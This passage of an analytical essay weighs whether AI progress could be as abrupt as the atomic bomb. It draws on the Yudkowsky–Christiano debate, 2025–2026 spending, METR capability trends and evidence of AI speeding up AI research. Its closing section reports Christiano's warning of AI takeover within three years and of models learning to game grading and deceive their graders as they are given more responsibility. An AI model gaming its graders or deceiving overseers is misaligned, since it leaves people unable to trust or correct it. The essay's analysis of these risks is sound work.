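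Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought Bensinger was underrating history. He argued that even if we can't learn about one technology from the physics of another, past cases show how rare great leaps of insight are and how people misjudge new inventions. Bensinger answered that neither would help anyone estimate the power of a nuclear explosion. He is right, but Ngo's point is relevant to whether one group is likely to find a shortcut that everyone else has missed.

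Holden Karnofsky, who ran a large charitable funder, worried about applying Bensinger's reasoning to other cases. If ignorance of the physical facts is enough to give a sudden leap in AI more than a 5% chance, he did not see how to avoid giving the same chance to countless startups that promise to revolutionize their industries. The investor Peter Thiel had backed many companies with grand plans for physical products, and Karnofsky thought none had come close to achieving them. Many physicists were similarly skeptical of the atomic bomb in 1939. Calculations changed their minds, and a startup with calculations as good as those of Frisch and Peierls would also deserve more than a 5% chance.

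### Choosing the graph afterwards

Each side suspected the other of picking its measures in hindsight. The quarrel started with Go. In the discussion of 21 September, Christiano and colleagues tried to work out how far DeepMind's programs had run ahead of the earlier trend. Christiano first counted in "stones", a unit of playing strength, and got five or six years. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had looked back and found a unit that made the past seem predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but he recalculated in Elo points, the usual rating scale. AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above a program from 2012, and earlier programs had gained roughly 200 points a year:

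(3,200 ÷ 200) − 5 = 11 years ahead

AI Impacts uses the same formula. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years. So a careful person's estimate of the jump nearly doubled within a few hours, even for a board game with numerical ratings.

Yudkowsky's own examples have a different fault. He said of the Wright Flyer that "previous stuff didn't fly". Every invention is a jump on a yes-or-no measure like that, including the first dishwasher, so the measure cannot identify the inventions that matter. World output has the reverse problem, because it adds up so many small things that hardly any single invention shows up in the total. An economist with only the growth figures for the late 1940s could not have known that one country had a weapon no other country could match.

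Christiano expected this argument to recur over AI. On 24 September, in the conversation he and colleagues had begun two days earlier, he predicted that some new AI ability would appear and that Yudkowsky would call it a leap. Christiano would then trace the trend backwards and find nothing unusual, and Yudkowsky would object that nobody had been measuring that trend at the time.

When Alexander published *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* in April 2022, Christiano still gave a sudden takeoff about one chance in three. The bomb proves that a huge project can produce nothing usable for years and then a weapon that destroys a city, but Christiano already accepted that such jumps were possible. Yudkowsky could use the bomb to change Christiano's estimate only if AI shared the features that made the bomb abrupt.

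Gradual progress can also be fast. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander observes that no point on Mount Everest is much higher than the point a millimetre away, yet nobody would want to ski down it. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. About as much time passed between the Manhattan Project getting top priority and the bombing of Hiroshima.

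The two men made more progress when they chose a measure before looking at the result. Christiano said it would surprise him if a clever idea helped more than spending four times as much on computation. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Christiano checked the original paper and found that the transformer beat earlier systems by a factor of about 100 on one translation test and 10 on another. He counted this as evidence against his view. He still expected such gains to shrink as the field grew, while Yudkowsky expected more of them.

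Other tests lacked a baseline. In a later conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky thought the program EfficientZero might refute Christiano's view, because it had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. But he then had trouble finding out how many frames its predecessor had needed.

Yudkowsky also suggested that events would fit his view better than Christiano's if a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before AI had sped up the world economy. Christiano put the chance of an automated proof before sustained growth of 7% a year at one in three. Yudkowsky put it at 40 to 65%, depending on how long the world had left. An automated proof before such growth is therefore 1.2 to 2 times as likely on Yudkowsky's figures as on Christiano's. Someone who had thought the two views equally probable should, after seeing such a proof, give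 Yudkowsky's view a probability of 55 to 66%.

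## Whether AI shares the conditions that made the bomb abrupt

The bomb arrived abruptly because a government spent a fortune on something that was useless until it was finished, hardly anyone had seen the opportunity coming, no source of energy lay between chemical and nuclear, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows how far each of these conditions applies to AI.

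### Spending as a share of the economy

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Their later plans for 2026, which Fortune listed in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), add up to as much as $740 billion. The Manhattan Project's spending peaked in 1944. As shares of American output in the same year, the amounts are:

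Manhattan Project, 1944: $939 million ÷ $224 billion ≈ 0.42%

Four companies, 2025: $410 billion ÷ $31 trillion ≈ 1.3%

Four companies, 2026 plans: $740 billion ÷ $32 trillion ≈ 2.3%

Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion, the least of the four companies. Even that would be about 0.45% of output, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's share. The comparison somewhat overstates spending on AI, because the companies' budgets also pay for things like Amazon's warehouses.

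The Manhattan Project's budget rose much more steeply than the four companies' spending. It grew more than a hundredfold once the government committed to the project, while the companies' spending will grow by about 80% in 2026 if their plans hold.

A bigger difference is that the Manhattan Project had nothing to use or sell until July 1945, while AI companies compete to sell each new model. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The gradual view depends on unfinished AI being useful, and customers now pay billions for systems that still make mistakes. In the 2021 discussion that Christiano and colleagues published, Yudkowsky said that GPT-3, then the leading language model, had very few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", and compared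 it to a self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations and is almost worthless. If AI had stayed that way, it would have resembled a lump of uranium just short of critical mass.

But the sales don't cover the costs. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Investors are partly paying for something they hope will be far more valuable than today's products, as the American government did when it funded the bomb.

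### Proposals for a state project

Some people want a government to do for AI what Groves did for the bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could handle superhuman AI. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all mental tasks.

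Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They thought a state racing for a monopoly on superhuman AI would threaten its rivals so severely that they would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The Manhattan Project avoided that danger because America's enemies knew little about it and couldn't reach its factories. A modern project would be much harder to hide, since large data centres need enormous amounts of electricity.

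The need for funding is also a weaker reason for a state project than it was in 1942. A new project that took the same share of economic output as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would cost about $134 billion a year, less than Meta alone plans to spend. A government could still speed up AI development by combining rival companies' chips in one training run. Epoch AI estimated in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025) that a national project could bring the largest training runs forward by about two years.

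The closest the American government has publicly come to a Manhattan Project for AGI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025 and compared to the original in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, a much narrower goal than AGI. Meanwhile, in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the government to back an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

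### What outsiders can see

AI attracts too much money to be called an overlooked opportunity, but a field of wide interest can still contain an overlooked idea. In 1937, for example, every physicist knew about uranium, but none had shown that its nucleus could split.

The secrecy around AI also differs from the secrecy around the bomb, because the public knows which companies are building AI but not how good their best models are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the companies have stronger models than the ones they release and use far more computing power on them than any customer can.

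METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined some of this hidden progress for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers.

Progress can look more abrupt to outsiders because they don't see unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once internal models are included, because they show a general speeding up. The bomb was only partly similar. The public learned of it suddenly after scientists had worked on it for years, but the first explosion was a leap for the scientists too.

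Several companies are close to the lead in AI. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first on Epoch AI's combined index of AI tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was just behind, level with another Anthropic model. The best models that anyone can download were six to seven months behind in tests of hacking ability. By comparison, the United States had the bomb for four years before the Soviet Union did.

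A short lead may be worth more in AI, though, because progress is so fast, but it may also be hard to keep. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model. Soviet spies similarly stole the design of the bomb.

### Steady trends

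METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

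At that pace, a lead of six to seven months means a three- to fourfold difference in task length. A four-year lead would mean about thirteen doublings, or a factor of roughly 10,000.

The trend has become steeper without an obvious break. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days over the longer run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might produce a sudden leap in 2025, but saw no very large jumps. The doubling time in November 2026 is about 110 days. *METR Time Horizons* (early 2026) had already found the same pace, about tenfold growth a year, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

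A single model can still look like a leap. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, when the best model's was about five hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The uncertainty range for that score was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the real improvement could have been anything from tiny to enormous. The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to Cotra's original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

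The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The tasks AI can complete may grow steadily longer, measured by how long they take humans, without growing steadily harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the horizon doubled at a constant rate across that range, the underlying ability must have improved faster over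 the later part of it.

AI also performs less well at work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR's smooth curve describes tidy tasks with checkable answers, and is a weaker guide to how soon AI will do a researcher's whole job.

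Costs have fallen quickly too. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost had dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which works out at 13-fold a year:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.47)⁴ ≈ 13

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of AI is falling four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. At 13-fold a year, AI's cost falls to a tenth in about eleven months. By Christiano's figures, atomic bombs took about five years to become ten times cheaper than firebombing.

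The price of a single capability can fall much faster than the average. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats Epoch AI's example of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science. The price fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents within 18 months, or roughly 725-fold. At the average rate, it would have fallen 47-fold over 18 months.

### Sudden scores

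Scores on some individual tests have changed abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mantell and Stewart describe a similar change in the strategy game Slay the Spire, where in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

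Percentages make such changes look more abrupt than they may be. Suppose a model scores 1%, so its odds of success are 1 to 99, and better models double those odds every month.

| Months after launch | Odds of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 2 | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| 4 | 16 to 99 | 14% |
| 6 | 64 to 99 | 39% |
| 8 | 256 to 99 | 72% |

Steady improvement would therefore produce almost exactly the rise seen on ARC-AGI-3, so the two scores are compatible with steady progress but don't prove it. Designers also tend to build new tests around things that current models can't do, so a score near zero at launch partly reflects their choice of tasks.

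AI has so far shown no gap like the one between chemical and nuclear energy. There were no weaker atomic bombs on the way to Fat Man, whereas AI models of intermediate ability keep appearing, and companies sell them.

The split between cost and capability recurs in AI in a weaker form. The cost of reaching a given score falls fairly steadily on average, while particular abilities can appear within months, much as explosive power per kilogram jumped in 1945 and its cost did not. But a score has no cost history until some model first reaches it, so a cost trend can't show a new ability arriving. In 1944 nobody could have bought a single bomb able to destroy a city at any price, and no graph of the price of explosives would have shown that this was about to change.

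### AI that speeds up AI research

The remaining condition is a feedback loop with a threshold. Yudkowsky was speculating when he compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor in 2008, but researchers have since measured how much AI helps to build AI.

METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on the company's own version of the Epoch AI index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR judged overall that progress on well-defined tasks had about doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

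This is the best public evidence of such a loop, but it is fragile. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR noted that Anthropic's unusually slow progress in earlier years could have inflated the result. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and AI had not yet carried out any major part of training a model by itself.

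Research also requires judgment, and AI is weaker at that. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Even so, the speed-up surprised forecasters who had expected AI to arrive soon. Lifland and colleagues, at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimate that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That agrees with METR's figures, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about an extra 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% in their most aggressive model. They now expect AI that can replace a company's whole research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately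 slow down.

A simple model shows why a smooth record so far cannot rule out a threshold. Suppose human researchers produce one unit of progress, and each unit makes AI useful enough to add k more. The additions form a series:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k), if k is below 1

| k | Total progress, relative to people alone |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.41 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
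| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If k rises from 0 to 0.5, progress only doubles. A further rise to 0.9 multiplies it by five, and the last step to 1 removes the limit. Someone who saw only the early part would see a modest, smooth acceleration. The model also implies that some warning is likely, because progress speeds up noticeably before k reaches 1.

In this model, a speed-up of 1.7 times implies a k of about 0.41, though this figure is only an illustration. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times would imply a k between about 0.2 and 0.6. The model also ignores the time each round takes and assumes that k stays constant.

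Tom Davidson breaks the loop into stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the evidence makes the first stage look much stronger than before. The second stage is less certain, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Progress had doubled in speed without faster growth in computing power, which counts against the view that a shortage of computing power would quickly cancel out any gain in labour. A shortage could still become a problem later. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours a self-sustaining acceleration but that it could "still go either way".

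METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones. Anthropic has also set its own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's July 2026 models might plausibly have crossed it already, but agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Companies use such thresholds to decide when to take precautions, not to measure where k reaches 1.

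### The olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky did make different forecasts about one result with a fixed deadline. They estimated the chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives their final forecasts as 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky. Christiano had raised his from under 4% after looking at past problems and medal scores, as he explained in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

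In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal performance on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reported that the model worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also announced a gold medal. The prediction market later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

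Yudkowsky had considered the result twice as likely as Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky's forecasts twice the weight of Christiano's. If no AI had won, the odds would have moved only slightly toward Christiano, by 92 to 84. One reader thought two to one was far too much, because neither man had studied the question closely, and suggested something like 1.05 to 1.

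Christiano had also written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on how hard people try than on the slow growth of models. But he thought it would reveal little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had worked on automated proofs and there was no trend to extend. He planned to raise his probability by less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem. OpenAI's model did this, solving five of the six problems and missing the last, which was the hardest under the rule he had set.

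Yudkowsky's suggested test with the Riemann hypothesis was also met in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). World output was growing nowhere near 7% a year at the time. Alpöge had guided the approach, so the proof was not fully automated. The proof is further evidence for Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would do remarkable things before it transformed the economy, but it should count for less than a separate test would, because both results depend on how quickly AI learned mathematics.

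### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

This danger could arise without a jump in ability. Models could become a little better at deceiving their graders each month while companies gave them slightly more responsible work, and no single step would look alarming. Gradual progress would let people test remedies on weaker models first, but only if they had time. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without a self-sustaining acceleration, and he thinks society could not handle that pace either.
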